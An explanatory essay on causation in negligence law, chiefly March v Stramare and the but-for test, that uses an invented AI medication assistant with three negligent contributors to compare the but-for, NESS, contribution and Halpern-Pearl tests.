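# The But-For Test and AI Harms with Several Causes: March v Stramare and Its Alternative

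## The but-for test and the several makers of an AI output

Courts usually start with the but-for test when deciding whether one person's wrong caused another person's harm. Under this test, a wrong is a cause of a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Kiefel (2015), then a judge of the High Court of Australia, repeats the view in her speech *Developments in the law relating to medical negligence* that courts throughout the world accept this kind of necessity as what the law should call causal. But in March v Stramare (1991), the High Court, the country's highest court, refused to make the but-for test the only test of causation, partly because it fails where each of several causes would have been enough on its own to produce the harm. Harms from AI systems can easily take that form, since several organisations usually contribute to a single output.

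### What a claimant in negligence has to prove

Courts apply the test most often in negligence, the part of the law that compensates people for harm done through carelessness. Modern negligence law dates from Donoghue v Stevenson (1932), a Scottish case about a woman who fell ill in 1928 after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. Her friend had bought the drink, and until then a manufacturer had been liable only to the purchaser. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that a manufacturer owes a duty to the person who ends up drinking its product, because people must take care towards anyone whom their carelessness might affect. The same principle could allow someone to sue the company that trained an AI model without ever having dealt with that company.

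A claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached the duty by failing to take reasonable care, that the claimant suffered damage, and that the breach caused the damage. The claim fails if any of these is not proved. The New South Wales Court of Appeal confirmed this in 2024 in a case about a shopper who fell on a piece of fruit. TurksLegal's *Negligence* (2024) summarises the decision.

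"Damage" here means the injury itself ("damages" are the money awarded for it). Kiefel calls it the gist of the action. A clinic that carelessly gives a patient ten times the right dose therefore owes that patient nothing in negligence if no injury results. If the patient is injured, they must still show that the carelessness caused the injury, and courts begin that inquiry with the but-for test.

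### Barnett and the imagined course of events

The standard illustration is a 1968 English case, *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee*. At about five in the morning on New Year's Day 1966, three night-watchmen drank some tea and began to vomit. Around eight they went to a hospital's casualty department and told a nurse. The doctor on duty did not see them, but told the nurse by telephone that they should go home and call their own doctors. One of the men, Mr Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning about five hours later, and his widow sued.

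She won on duty and on breach, because the men had come in and received advice, and the advice was careless. The judge thought that a hospital that closed its doors and took no patients might owe nothing to a man who turned up outside. This part of the decision has lasted. Thomas reports in *Supreme Court rules that hospital receptionist owes a duty of care* (2018) that the UK Supreme Court cited it fifty years later, when it held that a hospital owed care to a man with a head injury once the receptionist had booked him in.

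Mrs Barnett lost on causation, and every later use of the test copies the reasoning in her case. The court imagined the same morning, except that the hospital took reasonable care, so a doctor examined Mr Barnett and admitted him. Lawyers call this imagined version the counterfactual. The court may change only the hospital's conduct, and only as far as reasonable care required, so the arsenic remains because the hospital had not put it there. There was little or no chance that the staff would have given Mr Barnett the antidote in time, so he would still have died. The hospital's carelessness made no difference to the death and was therefore not a cause of it.

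The same test gave the opposite result in Rogers v Whitaker, which the High Court of Australia decided in 1992 and which Kiefel takes as her main example. A surgeon skilfully operated on a woman's right eye, which had been blind since a childhood accident, but he had not warned her of a rare complication that could affect the other eye. The complication occurred, and she lost the sight in her good eye, which left her almost totally blind. Both sides accepted at the trial that she would have refused the operation if he had warned her. She would then have kept her sight, so the failure to warn was a cause of her blindness.

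Other conditions also pass the test on those facts. Without the childhood accident there would have been no operation on the right eye, and without the operation there would have been no inflammation. The accident and the operation were each as necessary to her blindness as the missing warning, even though the accident was not the surgeon's fault. The test identifies every condition that the harm depended on, blameworthy or innocent, recent or decades old, and does not rank them.

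Under the but-for test, a wrong need only be a cause of the loss, not "the" cause, as an article in Hearsay, the journal of the Bar Association of Queensland, explains. It cites *Medlin v State Government Insurance Commission* (1995), where the High Court of Australia held that sorting causes into "pre-eminent" and "subsidiary" does not automatically settle causation. The High Court took a similar view in *Strong v Woolworths Limited* (2012), accepting that a defendant's negligence can be a necessary condition of the harm without being the only one. A defendant therefore cannot disprove causation by pointing to other causes if its own wrong was also necessary. The claimant bears the burden of proof and, in New South Wales, must prove every fact relevant to causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not.

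### The chain behind an AI output

An AI system's answer has many necessary conditions, and different organisations control them. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), the Australian Government's advice to organisations taking up AI, distinguishes the AI model, which a learning algorithm produces from data, from the AI system, which combines the model with the other components around it. In traditional software, programmers write all the logic, so if a program gave a wrong dose, someone could in principle find the line of code with the wrong number. AI developers instead set an objective, choose a dataset and run a learning algorithm, so a wrong number in the data can appear in an answer even though no programmer wrote it into a rule.

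The chain begins with the base model, the general model that a developer trains before others adapt it. For a system that answers in words, this is a large language model, which has learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. The developer controls the training data, what the training rewards, and which safety tests the model must pass before release. Reed, Austria and colleagues observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that developers know the limits and common failures of their models but do not know how other people will use them.

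Another firm may then fine-tune the base model, training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular use. This divides control between the two companies. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes fine-tuning as joint creation, in which the upstream company supplies the base model and the computers for the extra training, and the downstream firm supplies data and expertise in its field. The paper gives the example of two firms that each fine-tuned OpenAI's models on their own legal data. Whoever picks the data controls what the fine-tuning teaches, but usually cannot see how that combines with what the base model had already learned.

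After that comes the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. It writes the standing instructions that accompany every question. It decides which documents the system can draw on, often by placing them directly in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. It also decides on checks, such as a rule that blocks certain answers or a person who reviews them. What it mostly cannot do is inspect the model. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) makes this point about businesses that rent a model as a service: they send inputs and get outputs back, without necessarily having any insight into its inner workings. (The word "deployer" has two uses. The EU's AI Act gives it to the organisation that uses a system, which is the sense here. Reed and colleagues keep it for the firm in the middle that adapts the model, and call the organisation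 at the end the user.)

The person who types the question also has some control over the output. A nurse who enters the wrong body weight may get the wrong dose from a faultless system.

Chance also affects what a model produces. A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software usually draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) likens the model to a die with astronomically many sides, whose maker chose its shape but not the roll. The developer and the fine-tuning firm shape the probabilities, and a deployer can often reduce the randomness, but nobody picks the individual draw. Hilbert concludes that people can still be responsible despite chance, and that the inquiry moves back to whether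 those who shaped the probabilities took enough care.

No one in this chain sees all of it. Reed and colleagues give several reasons why the organisation at the end may not know about a risk that someone further up created. The supplier may know and keep quiet, most likely for commercial confidentiality, or may not know either. The risk may also arise only when the components work together. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) divides the chain into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and similarly concludes that risks from separate suppliers can interact and that their effect on the finished system is hard to deduce. Hopkins (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, adds that these chains are not modular enough for anyone to isolate a failure and correct it easily. The Australian guidance accepts that a single organisation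 may not have full knowledge or control of the factors that make a system risky.

Reed and colleagues worry that the unpredictable conduct of autonomous systems may break the causal link between a harm and any particular human. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, thinks it is misleading to call AI systems autonomous. On her account, people's conduct causes the harm and AI systems mediate it, and the main difficulty for liability is that causation is spread across so many people. Kim's description seems to fit better where a system makes a recommendation and leaves a human to act. Reed and colleagues also say that autonomy does not alter regulatory responsibility where an AI merely analyses and presents information. Their worry applies more strongly to software agents that carry out transactions on their own.

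Claimants have already begun to sue more than one party in the AI supply chain. In Garcia v Character Technologies, an American case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, Google remained a defendant although it had not deployed the chatbot. Hilbert recounts the allegation that Google had contributed the underlying technology knowing the risks. Hilbert also describes a supply chain in which one company provides the data, another trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it, and admits that proving each one's causal contribution is difficult under existing law.

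### The medication assistant

Dosing errors caused by several parties are older than machine learning. *AI & Liability*, a guide by the law firm Mallesons, describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that delivered at least six fatal or near-fatal doses to cancer patients in the 1980s. A coding error was partly to blame, but the design also had problems, and upgrades at various hospitals introduced more. People still debate how liability should be divided. The guide also notes that Australia has no general legislation on liability for damage from AI, so a patient harmed in a similar way today would have to rely on existing law, including negligence.

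In an invented case, a nurse at a clinic correctly enters a patient's details into an AI medication assistant and asks how much of a drug to give. The assistant recommends a dangerous dose. The nurse has no reason to doubt it and gives the drug, and the patient is seriously injured.

Three organisations had made mistakes before the nurse typed anything. The developer's base model fails to check doses against a safe maximum; call this M. The supplier that fine-tuned the model for medical work had the wrong dose in its fine-tuning data; call this D. And the clinic, which is the deployer, had placed an outdated dose table in the prompt, with the same wrong dose in it; call this C. The harm follows a simple rule:

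Harm occurs if M AND (D OR C).

In words, the patient is harmed if the check is missing and the wrong dose gets into the answer by at least one of two routes. M, D and C were all present on the day. For now, we ignore random sampling and assume that the assistant gives the dangerous dose whenever the rule's conditions are met.

Suppose also that each organisation owed the patient a duty of care and breached it. In a real case the defendants would dispute this, and a developer might well deny owing a duty to the patients of a clinic it had never heard of. Assuming duty, breach and damage leaves only causation in dispute.

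The but-for test can be applied to the supplier as the judge applied it to the hospital in Barnett. If the fine-tuning data had been correct and nothing else had changed, the assistant would have taken the wrong dose from the clinic's outdated table in the prompt. Nothing would have checked the dose, and the patient would have suffered the same injury. If the clinic's table had been removed instead and the supplier's error had remained, the assistant would have used the same wrong dose from its fine-tuning, and again nothing would have checked it.

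| Course of events | M: no check against a safe maximum | D: wrong dose in fine-tuning data | C: outdated table in prompt | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Present | Present | Present | Yes |
| Remove D alone | Present | Absent | Present | Yes |
| Remove C alone | Present | Present | Absent | Yes |

(A real model might behave less neatly. Deleting the old table and replacing it with a current one are different corrections, and a model might respond to them differently. The example assumes that the harm follows either way.)

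The supplier can therefore say, truthfully, that the patient would have suffered the same injury if its data had been perfect, and the clinic can say the same about its table. Both answers succeed on the but-for test, as the hospital's did in Barnett. But the watchman in Barnett would have died anyway from a poison for which the hospital bore no blame, whereas the supplier and the clinic each rely on the other's negligence to show that this patient would have been injured anyway.

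## What the High Court decided in March v Stramare

March v Stramare also involved two careless parties, the defendants and the injured man. Unlike the supplier and the clinic, the defendants could not say that the injury would have happened anyway. They argued instead that the man's own carelessness was its only cause.

### The collision in Frome Street

At about one in the morning on 15 March 1985, a truck was parked along the centre line of Frome Street, a six-lane road in Adelaide. Danny Stefanato had left it there with its parking lights and hazard lights on while he moved crates of fruit and vegetables for his employer, E & MH Stramare. A driver named March, who was drunk and speeding, ran into the back of it at about 60 kilometres an hour. His blood alcohol level was 0.221 per cent, more than four times the 0.05 limit that now applies to most Australian drivers. March sued Stefanato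 and the company for his injuries.

The trial judge, Justice Perry, found fault on both sides. Survive Law (2023), a website for law students, quotes his findings. Alcohol had impaired March's ability to judge speed and distance, along with his vision, co-ordination and reaction times. But Stefanato had been negligent too, because he should have realised that a truck in the middle of the street might endanger oncoming vehicles even with its lights on. Perry put 30 per cent of the responsibility on Stefanato and the company and 70 per cent on March, who could therefore recover 30 per cent of his loss. (For comparison, McCabes' *Contributory Negligence Summaries* (2023), a law firm's list of such reductions, gives 60 per cent for a drunk driver who overtook at speed on the crest of a hill.)

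Both sides appealed. Stefanato and the company said March's driving was the only cause of his injuries, and March said 70 per cent was too much. In 1989 the Full Court of the Supreme Court of South Australia agreed with the defendants by two judges to one, so March was awarded nothing. He appealed again, and on 24 April 1991 all five judges of the High Court decided in his favour and restored the trial judge's division.

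Under the older common law, claimants whose negligence had contributed to their injuries usually recovered nothing. Parliaments replaced that rule with statutes that let courts divide the loss. In South Australia, the relevant provision was section 27a(3) of the Wrongs Act 1936. But a defendant bears a share only if its wrong was a cause of the loss, so the whole claim would fail if the parking was not a cause.

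The High Court therefore had to decide whether March's later negligence excused Stefanato's. This is the causal question in the catchwords (the list of issues at the head of a reported case), which are reproduced in Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *March v Stramare (E & M H) Pty Ltd* (1991). Nothing in the list concerns two wrongs that were each enough to cause the injury.

### Mason's argument

Chief Justice Mason wrote the leading judgment, and Justices Toohey and Gaudron agreed with him. He began by distinguishing courts, which look for causes to decide who is legally responsible, from scientists and philosophers, who look for causes to explain events. He therefore put scientific and philosophical notions of causation aside and treated causation as a question of fact, which a court answers by applying common sense to the particular case. He took this formula from Lord Reid's 1953 House of Lords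 judgment in *Stapley v Gypsum Mines*. Lord Reid and Mason are both cited for the same point in the High Court of Australia's decision in *Chappel v Hart* (1998).

Mason accepted that the but-for test has an important role as a negative test, since a wrong that fails it is usually not a cause. But in the sentence that Survive Law quotes as the holding, he denied that it "ever was or now should become the exclusive test" of causation in negligence.

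His reasons came from three kinds of case in which he thought that something besides the but-for test affected the answer. Edelman (2014), in *Unnecessary Causation*, sets them out with page references and adds illustrations. (James Edelman was then a judge of the Supreme Court of Western Australia, and he wrote as a critic of the common-sense approach.)

Sometimes a wrong puts the victim where the injury happens without making the injury more likely. Edelman gives the example of a taxi driver who speeds dangerously, in breach of the contract with the passenger. A falling tree then hits the taxi. The speeding was necessary for the injury, because the taxi would have been somewhere else at a lawful speed. But speeding does not increase the risk of being hit by a falling tree, and on another day it might have carried the passenger safely past. Similarly, suppose the clinic carelessly kept the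 patient waiting for an hour, and the nurse then consulted the medication assistant during a brief fault that a punctual appointment would have avoided. The delay would pass the but-for test, yet few people would call it a cause of the overdose.

Mason next considered intervening acts, which are later acts by the victim or someone else that may relieve the earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. Lawyers say that such an act "breaks the chain of causation". In M'Kew v Holland, a British case, the defendant had negligently injured a man's leg, and the man later tried to go down a steep staircase with no handrail and no help. The House of Lords held that his attempt broke the chain. The leg injury was still a necessary condition of what happened on the stairs, so the but-for test could not explain why the defendant escaped liability for it. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré give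 a starker example, in which one person supplies arsenic and another deliberately uses it to kill.

Finally, some injuries have multiple sufficient causes, meaning that two or more acts would each have been enough to cause the injury. Once the developer has left out the dose check, either the supplier's mistake or the clinic's would have been enough. The but-for test therefore treats neither mistake as a cause.

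The but-for test makes opposite errors in these cases. With the taxi and the staircase, it counts as causes wrongs for which courts may not want to hold anyone liable, so a court needs a further reason to exclude them. When there are multiple sufficient causes, it excludes wrongs that most people would want to include, and a court would need a reason to count them. Mason's answer to both problems was that value judgments and policy considerations necessarily enter into the assessment of causation, and that a court should use them openly along with common sense.

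Applying this approach to the truck, Mason did not accept that March's driving broke the chain of causation, even though it came after the parking and was much the worse of the two wrongs. Parking a truck in the middle of a road at night is careless largely because someone driving badly may run into it. A later careless act does not excuse an earlier wrong that created the risk of that act. Both wrongs were therefore causes, and the court could divide the loss.

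The judges in March also distinguished causation from foreseeability, which is whether a reasonable person would have expected harm of that kind. Survive Law quotes the earlier High Court decisions on which they relied. In Chapman v Hearse (1961), a second careless driver killed a doctor who had stopped to help after a road accident. The court held that reasonable foreseeability marks how far a wrongdoer's responsibility extends and is not itself a test of causation. In Mahony v Kruschich (1985), the court added that if damage was foreseeable and would not have occurred but for the first wrong, a judge must be able to draw a clear line before treating it as the result of the second wrongdoer's negligence alone.

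These rulings matter for the medication assistant because a person usually stands between its answer and the patient. In the example, the nurse had no reason to doubt the dose. Suppose instead that the dose was plainly odd and a careful nurse would have questioned it. The developer, the supplier and the clinic might all argue that the nurse's carelessness broke the chain of causation. After March, that argument looks weak, at least for ordinary inattention, because the danger of recommending a wrong dose is that someone will give it. A nurse who saw that the dose was lethal and gave it on purpose would be much closer to Hart and Honoré's poisoner.

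### Deane's reasons

Justice Deane reached the same result in a separate judgment. He accepted that an attentive driver would probably have seen the truck's lights and avoided it, but he considered the defendants still liable because they owed a duty of care to all road users, including drunk ones. March had also been negligent, so the statute required the court to divide responsibility between him and the defendants.

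Deane gave several reasons for refusing to make the but-for test the only test of causation. Earlier decisions were against any single, definite test. The but-for test also counts things as causes that nobody would describe that way, such as having a head as a cause of being decapitated.

His other objection was that where an injury has two independent and sufficient causes, the but-for test could lead a court to conclude that it had no cause at all, because the injury would have happened without either one alone. This is probably the most persuasive argument against the test, because something plainly caused the injury.

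The result is slightly less absurd in the case of the medication assistant. If the developer had built in the check, the assistant would not have recommended the dangerous dose, so the missing check passes the but-for test and the injury has at least one negligent cause. But a court that used only this test would hold the developer responsible for failing to catch the error and find that neither of the organisations that supplied the wrong dose had caused any harm.

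### McHugh's disagreement

Justice McHugh agreed that March should win but thought that the but-for test should be the only test of causation. He considered cases in which both the claimant's negligence and the defendant's were necessary for the damage. If a court in such a case says that the defendant's negligence was not a cause, he reasoned, it cannot have reached that conclusion by logic or by any scientific or philosophical theory. It must be using a rule that allows it to make a value judgment that the defendant should not be legally responsible.

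McHugh did not object to such rules, but he wanted courts to acknowledge that they are limits on liability based on policy. He thought they belonged under remoteness, the part of negligence law that cuts off liability for consequences too distant from the wrong. He also feared that relying on common sense would make decisions less consistent, since judges could reach different answers on similar facts without having to identify where they disagreed.

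The reasons in the case also discuss one way to set such a limit openly, which Lord Denning had suggested in Roe v Minister of Health (1954). A court should ask whether the consequence falls fairly within the risk that the negligence created. On this approach, March's injuries were within the risk, because the parking was dangerous in that it could lead to a collision. The speeding taxi driver would not be liable for the falling tree, because the danger of speeding is that the taxi will hit something or somebody. A court can reach the acceptable answer in both cases without denying that the speeding was a cause.

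That is a good answer to the complaint that the but-for test finds too many causes. Edelman (2015), in *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility*, likewise thinks that Mason's worries about intervening acts and about wrongs that merely place the victim at the scene gave no reason to adopt a common-sense test. But the answer does not help with multiple sufficient causes, because a rule that limits liability cannot restore it once the but-for test has excluded both wrongs. To make the supplier or the clinic liable, a court would need a rule that extends liability beyond necessary causes. McHugh's demand for openness would require the court to give its reasons for that rule too.

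### Whether the but-for test had been the only test before

Mason denied that the but-for test "ever was" the exclusive test, which contradicts some accounts of March as the end of a period in which Australian courts used nothing else. He may have described the past in a way that suited his conclusion, but other sources support him. Edelman says that the common-sense approach began much earlier than 1991, although March made it well known. Lord Reid's formula was nearly forty years old by then. In 1968 Justice Windeyer of the High Court quoted a warning against lawyers joining philosophers in their controversies about causes. And in Royall v The Queen, a criminal case that the High Court also decided in 1991, the majority approved a common-sense direction to juries that came from a Western Australian judgment of 1981.

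The claim is more accurate about scholars. McHugh observed that many academic writers, and probably most, thought that no causal question remained once the but-for test was satisfied. Edelman goes further and says that the test was for a time the dominant approach, which Australia then abandoned. So March changed how Australian lawyers thought and argued about causation, but it does not seem to have replaced a settled rule that the but-for test alone decided every case.

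### What the facts required

The facts of March satisfied the but-for test, although summaries often present it as a case in which the test failed. March would not have hit the truck if Stefanato had not left it in the middle of the road, and he would probably have seen its lights and driven round it if he had been sober and attentive. Both wrongs were necessary for the collision. Edelman calls the answer to the but-for inquiry simple. According to Survive Law's paraphrase, the closing passage of the reasons includes a finding that the damage would not have occurred but for the defendants' breach of duty.

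The medication assistant differs in the two wrongs that supplied the dose:

| Wrong removed, with everything else left as it was | Would the injury still have happened? |
|---|---|
| Parking the truck in the middle of the road | No |
| March's drunken driving | Probably not |
| The developer's missing dose check (M) | No |
| The supplier's wrong fine-tuning data (D) | Yes |
| The clinic's outdated dose table (C) | Yes |

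March's claim resembles the patient's claim against the developer. In both, several wrongs combined to cause the harm, the defendant's wrong was necessary, and the defendant wants to blame the others. The result in March is direct authority that other people's negligence does not by itself excuse such a defendant. The claims against the supplier and the clinic depend instead on what Mason and Deane wrote about multiple sufficient causes, and neither judge needed those remarks to decide whether March should win. McHugh used the but-for test and reached the same result.

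The reasoning on which a decision rests is its *ratio decidendi*, and lower courts must follow it. Anything else the judges say about the law is *obiter dicta*, "things said by the way", which may persuade a later court but does not bind it. The line between the two is not always clear. The common-sense approach is arguably part of the ratio of March, because the majority used it to decide that the drunken driving had not broken the chain of causation. The remarks about multiple sufficient causes are much harder to bring within the ratio, because the case involved no such causes.

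Remarks of this kind can still carry considerable weight, depending on who made them and how carefully. In Farah Constructions v Say-Dee (2007), the High Court criticised a state appeal court for departing from the "seriously considered dicta" of a High Court majority. Mason's remarks seem to qualify, because he offered them as a reason for rejecting the exclusive test, two judges agreed with him, and Deane made the same point separately. An Australian trial judge would be unwise to ignore them. The High Court can depart even from its own binding decisions, so it could also depart from these remarks.

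Other courts soon applied *March*. In *State Rail Authority of NSW v Wiegold* (1991), the New South Wales Court of Appeal applied it to a worker whose injury had left him short of money, and who had then grown cannabis and lost his job. Neither would have happened but for the injury, but the majority refused to compensate him for the consequences of his crime. Courts still use Mason's opening passage, and Dietrich (2025) notes that the Western Australian Court of Appeal cited it in 2020.

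Later High Court judgments have been less definite about wrongs that were not necessary to the harm. The article in Hearsay quotes another passage from Medlin, in which the court said that failing the but-for test will "commonly (but not always)" exclude causation. The words in brackets leave room for multiple sufficient causes, although Medlin was not such a case either, since it concerned an injured man's decision to retire early. In Amaca v Booth (2011), a case about asbestos, three judges cited Mason's pages and called the test troublesome where several acts or events had led to an injury. According to Edelman, Justice Heydon said in the same case that satisfying the test was necessary for causation, though not always sufficient.

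The patient's claims against the supplier and the clinic would depend on which of those formulations a court applies. If a claimant must always satisfy the but-for test, both claims fail, and common sense can only narrow liability further. If failing the test usually, but not always, rules out causation, a court may still find that each wrong dose was a cause. Legislation now governs the question in most Australian negligence cases, but wrongs that were not necessary for the harm raise the same problem under it. Mason did not explain how a court should recognise a cause that makes no difference to the outcome, other than by applying common sense, and the facts of March did not require him to.

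## Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed more exact tests of causation than Mason's appeal to common sense. These tests give the same result for most accidents, including the collision in March v Stramare, and differ mainly when a harm had more causes than were needed to produce it.

### Four ways for causes to combine

Sometimes every factor is necessary, as both wrongs were in March. The same would be true of the medication assistant if the clinic had never added its dose table, because either correcting the wrong dose in the supplier's data or adding the missing check would then have prevented the injury. The but-for test works well here and treats both mistakes as causes.

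Other harms have multiple sufficient causes. Stapleton, in *Factual Causation*, imagines two hunters who carelessly shoot a walker, when either bullet would have killed him instantly. Esposito (2021), in *Change of Course*, repeats the classic American example of two negligently started forest fires that merge and destroy a property. The supplier's wrong data and the clinic's outdated table are like the two fires. Edelman objects that nothing is sufficient by itself, because a bullet kills only if, for example, the gun works and the victim does not duck. Likewise, the supplier's mistake was sufficient only because the developer had left out the check. "Sufficient" here has to mean sufficient given everything else that was in place.

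In a third group of cases, small contributions add up until they pass a threshold. Five members of a club's committee vote, independently and in breach of duty, to expel another member, and three votes are enough. No single vote is necessary or sufficient for the expulsion. Stapleton also borrows an example in which three people separately lean on a parked car, and the force of any two is enough to send it down a mountain. In an AI version, suppose the clinic has no table and five publishers each carelessly supply a document with the wrong dose for the fine-tuning. The model learns the dose if at least three documents contain it.

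Finally, one factor may act before another can, which philosophers call pre-emption. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, retells a story by the American law professor Richard Wright. Paula poisons Victoria's tea and Victoria drinks it, but Sharon shoots her dead before the poison works. Victoria would have died anyway, but the shot killed her and the poison did not. Now suppose that the medication assistant uses the clinic's table whenever the table lists the drug, and otherwise relies on its fine-tuning. The table lists the drug, so the wrong dose comes from there and the supplier's error plays no part. If the clinic had deleted the table, the assistant would have given the supplier's wrong dose instead. (If reasonable care required the clinic to replace the table with a current one, the assistant would have found the right dose in it, and the clinic's mistake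 would pass the but-for test.)

Pre-emption and multiple sufficient causes can look the same. In both, an error in either the clinic's table or the supplier's data is enough to injure the patient, so correcting only one would not prevent the injury. To tell them apart, a court has to know how the assistant arrived at its answer.

### Necessary to a sufficient set

For the harm rule M AND (D OR C), the but-for test picks out only M, the developer's missing check. The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test picks out all three mistakes. Hart and Honoré first described the idea, and Wright worked it out in detail in 1985. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, quotes the definition, which in substance says that a condition was a cause if some set of actual earlier conditions was sufficient for the result but would not have been sufficient without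 it.

The set containing only M, the missing check, and D, the wrong dose in the supplier's fine-tuning data, is enough to injure the patient. M is not enough without D, because a model with no safety check does no harm if it has no wrong dose to give. D is therefore necessary to a sufficient set, which makes it a cause. The same argument with M and C makes the clinic's table a cause. M is also a cause, because D alone would not have been enough, since the check would have caught the dose.

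The argument about the supplier works only because the set leaves out the clinic's table. In the full set of M, D and C, the supplier's mistake is not necessary, since the table does the same job. The but-for test in effect always uses the full set. NESS allows any selection from the facts, so long as the selection is sufficient for the harm. Wright, in *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability*, calls this weaker requirement "weak necessity". (The High Court of Australia used similar language about completing a set of conditions in Strong v Woolworths.)

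NESS combines older philosophical ideas about causes. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, point out that David Hume gave two definitions of a cause in the eighteenth century and seems to have thought them equivalent. The first treats a cause as sufficient, because things like it are always followed by things like the effect, and the second treats it as necessary, because the effect would not have existed without it. John Stuart Mill later argued that an effect rarely, if ever, follows from a single condition, and that laws of nature connect it with a set of conditions. NESS requires the set to be sufficient for the effect and each member to be necessary to the set. Wright and Puppe conclude that the but-for test is only a corollary of NESS, and that the but-for test works when a harm has no surplus causes.

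NESS also deals with thresholds. Any three of the five votes are enough to expel the club member, and each vote is necessary for its group of three to be enough, so all five are causes. For the same reason, each of the five publishers' documents is a cause of the patient's injury.

Pre-emption is more difficult for NESS because the result depends on what "sufficient" means, and Wright did not define it mathematically. Poisoning the tea and drinking it seem to be sufficient for Victoria's death, which would make the poison a cause. Wright answered that the poison would be a cause only if she was still alive when it took effect. Halpern, a computer scientist, objects that adding this condition does not make the set any more sufficient. If Victoria has drunk poisoned tea, either she is alive when the poison takes effect and dies of it, or she is already dead, so she dies in both cases. One could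 also keep adding conditions, such as that she was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote.

Halpern repairs the test by requiring strong sufficiency, which means the set must remain sufficient whatever other facts one adds to it. Victoria did not die of the poison, and once that fact is added, the poison and the tea no longer guarantee her death. The test therefore stops counting the poison as a cause but still counts the shot. The repair also works for the assistant that reads the table first. That assistant did not take the dose from its fine-tuning, and once that fact is added, M and D no longer guarantee an injury, so the clinic's mistake is a cause and the supplier's is not. If the assistant used both sources, no such fact exists, and both mistakes remain causes.

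### Contribution

Stapleton thinks the simplicity of the but-for test has distracted courts from a wider idea, that a factor is a cause if it contributes in any way to the existence of the harm. One vote contributes to the club's decision because it is part of the unanimous resolution, an undifferentiated whole that produces the result. Similarly, one person's push is part of the total force on the car. She treats NESS as an algorithm for representing contribution when it is hard to see, so M, D and C are all causes on her account too.

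Stapleton and Wright explain this result differently. Wright thinks causation consists in the operation of laws of nature. Stapleton writes of relations that the law "chooses to designate as causal" because it is interested in imposing liability on people who stand in them. She adds that once the law has made that choice, whether a particular factor contributed is a matter of fact.

The idea of contribution is harder to apply to omissions. Stapleton describes a doctor who carelessly leaves critical information out of a patient's record and a later doctor who carelessly never asks for the record. Neither could have prevented the harm alone. Stapleton sees plausible reasons for treating both omissions as causes but admits that academics disagree. Similarly, a developer might fail to warn a clinic about a dosing fault while the clinic ignores all the developer's notices. One difficulty is that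 the clinic's failure to read notices hardly seems to contribute to the harm if the developer never sent the warning.

We must also decide whose omissions to consider. Many others could have supplied the missing dose check, such as the company that rented out the servers. In Halpern's version of this problem, a patient goes untreated in a hospital with 100 doctors, only one of whom was assigned to him. Treatment by any of the other 99 would also have helped, but it seems wrong to call their inaction a cause of his illness. Halpern considers only alternatives at least as normal as what happened, which excludes treatment by the other 99 because doctors do not normally treat patients assigned to someone else. Negligence law gets a similar result because courts consider causation only when someone has breached a duty.

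Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, and Stapleton insist that the causal question should concern the wrongful part of the conduct. If a driver hits a child at 40 miles an hour where 30 would have been reasonable, the court asks whether the extra speed contributed, because driving itself is not wrongful. For the supplier, the question is whether the wrong dose in its data contributed to the injury, not whether the fine-tuning as a whole did.

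### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and another computer scientist, Judea Pearl, developed a more formal method. They describe a case with variables, and with equations that determine the values of some variables from the values of others. To test a possible cause, they change the value of its variable by hand and recalculate everything that depends on it. In the case of the medication assistant, M, D and C can each be 1 if the organisation made its mistake and 0 if it did not, and H can be 1 if the patient is injured. The rule for the harm becomes:

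H = M × max(D, C)

Here max(D, C) is the larger of the two values, so H is 1 only if M is 1 and at least one of D and C is 1. On the day of the injury, all four variables were 1. Changing M to 0 makes H 0, so M is a but-for cause and therefore a cause under every version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. Changing D to 0 leaves H at 1, because C is still 1.

The original 2001 version and the updated 2005 version apply the but-for test under a contingency, which can include things that did not happen. If C is set to 0, as if the clinic had never added its table, H depends on D, because the patient is injured if D is 1 and unharmed if D is 0. Both versions also require that, with D at 1, the harm still occurs when the other variables return to their actual values. Without this requirement, pre-empted factors like the poison would count as causes. D meets it because the patient is also injured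 when C returns to 1, so D is a cause. The same steps show that C is also a cause.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changes the rule about contingencies. The test may now hold other variables only at their actual values. C was actually 1, and with C held at 1 the patient is injured whatever the value of D, so D is not a cause by itself. Changing both D and C to 0 makes H 0, so the two mistakes form a joint cause. All versions of the definition also require a cause to be minimal, meaning that it contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a lit cigarette can be a cause of a fire, but "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" does not count as one, because the sneeze adds nothing. Similarly, M and D are not a joint cause, because changing M alone is enough to make H 0.

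| Test | Missing check (M) | Wrong fine-tuning data (D) | Outdated table (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| NESS | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Stapleton's contribution account | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Halpern-Pearl, original and updated | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Halpern-Pearl, modified | Cause | Part of a joint cause | Part of a joint cause |

The versions may differ mostly in their labels. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones, and remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to these parts. The modified version has the advantage of separating the developer, whose mistake was necessary, from the supplier and the clinic. But it doesn't settle whether being part of a joint cause is enough for liability, so a court would still have to decide that.

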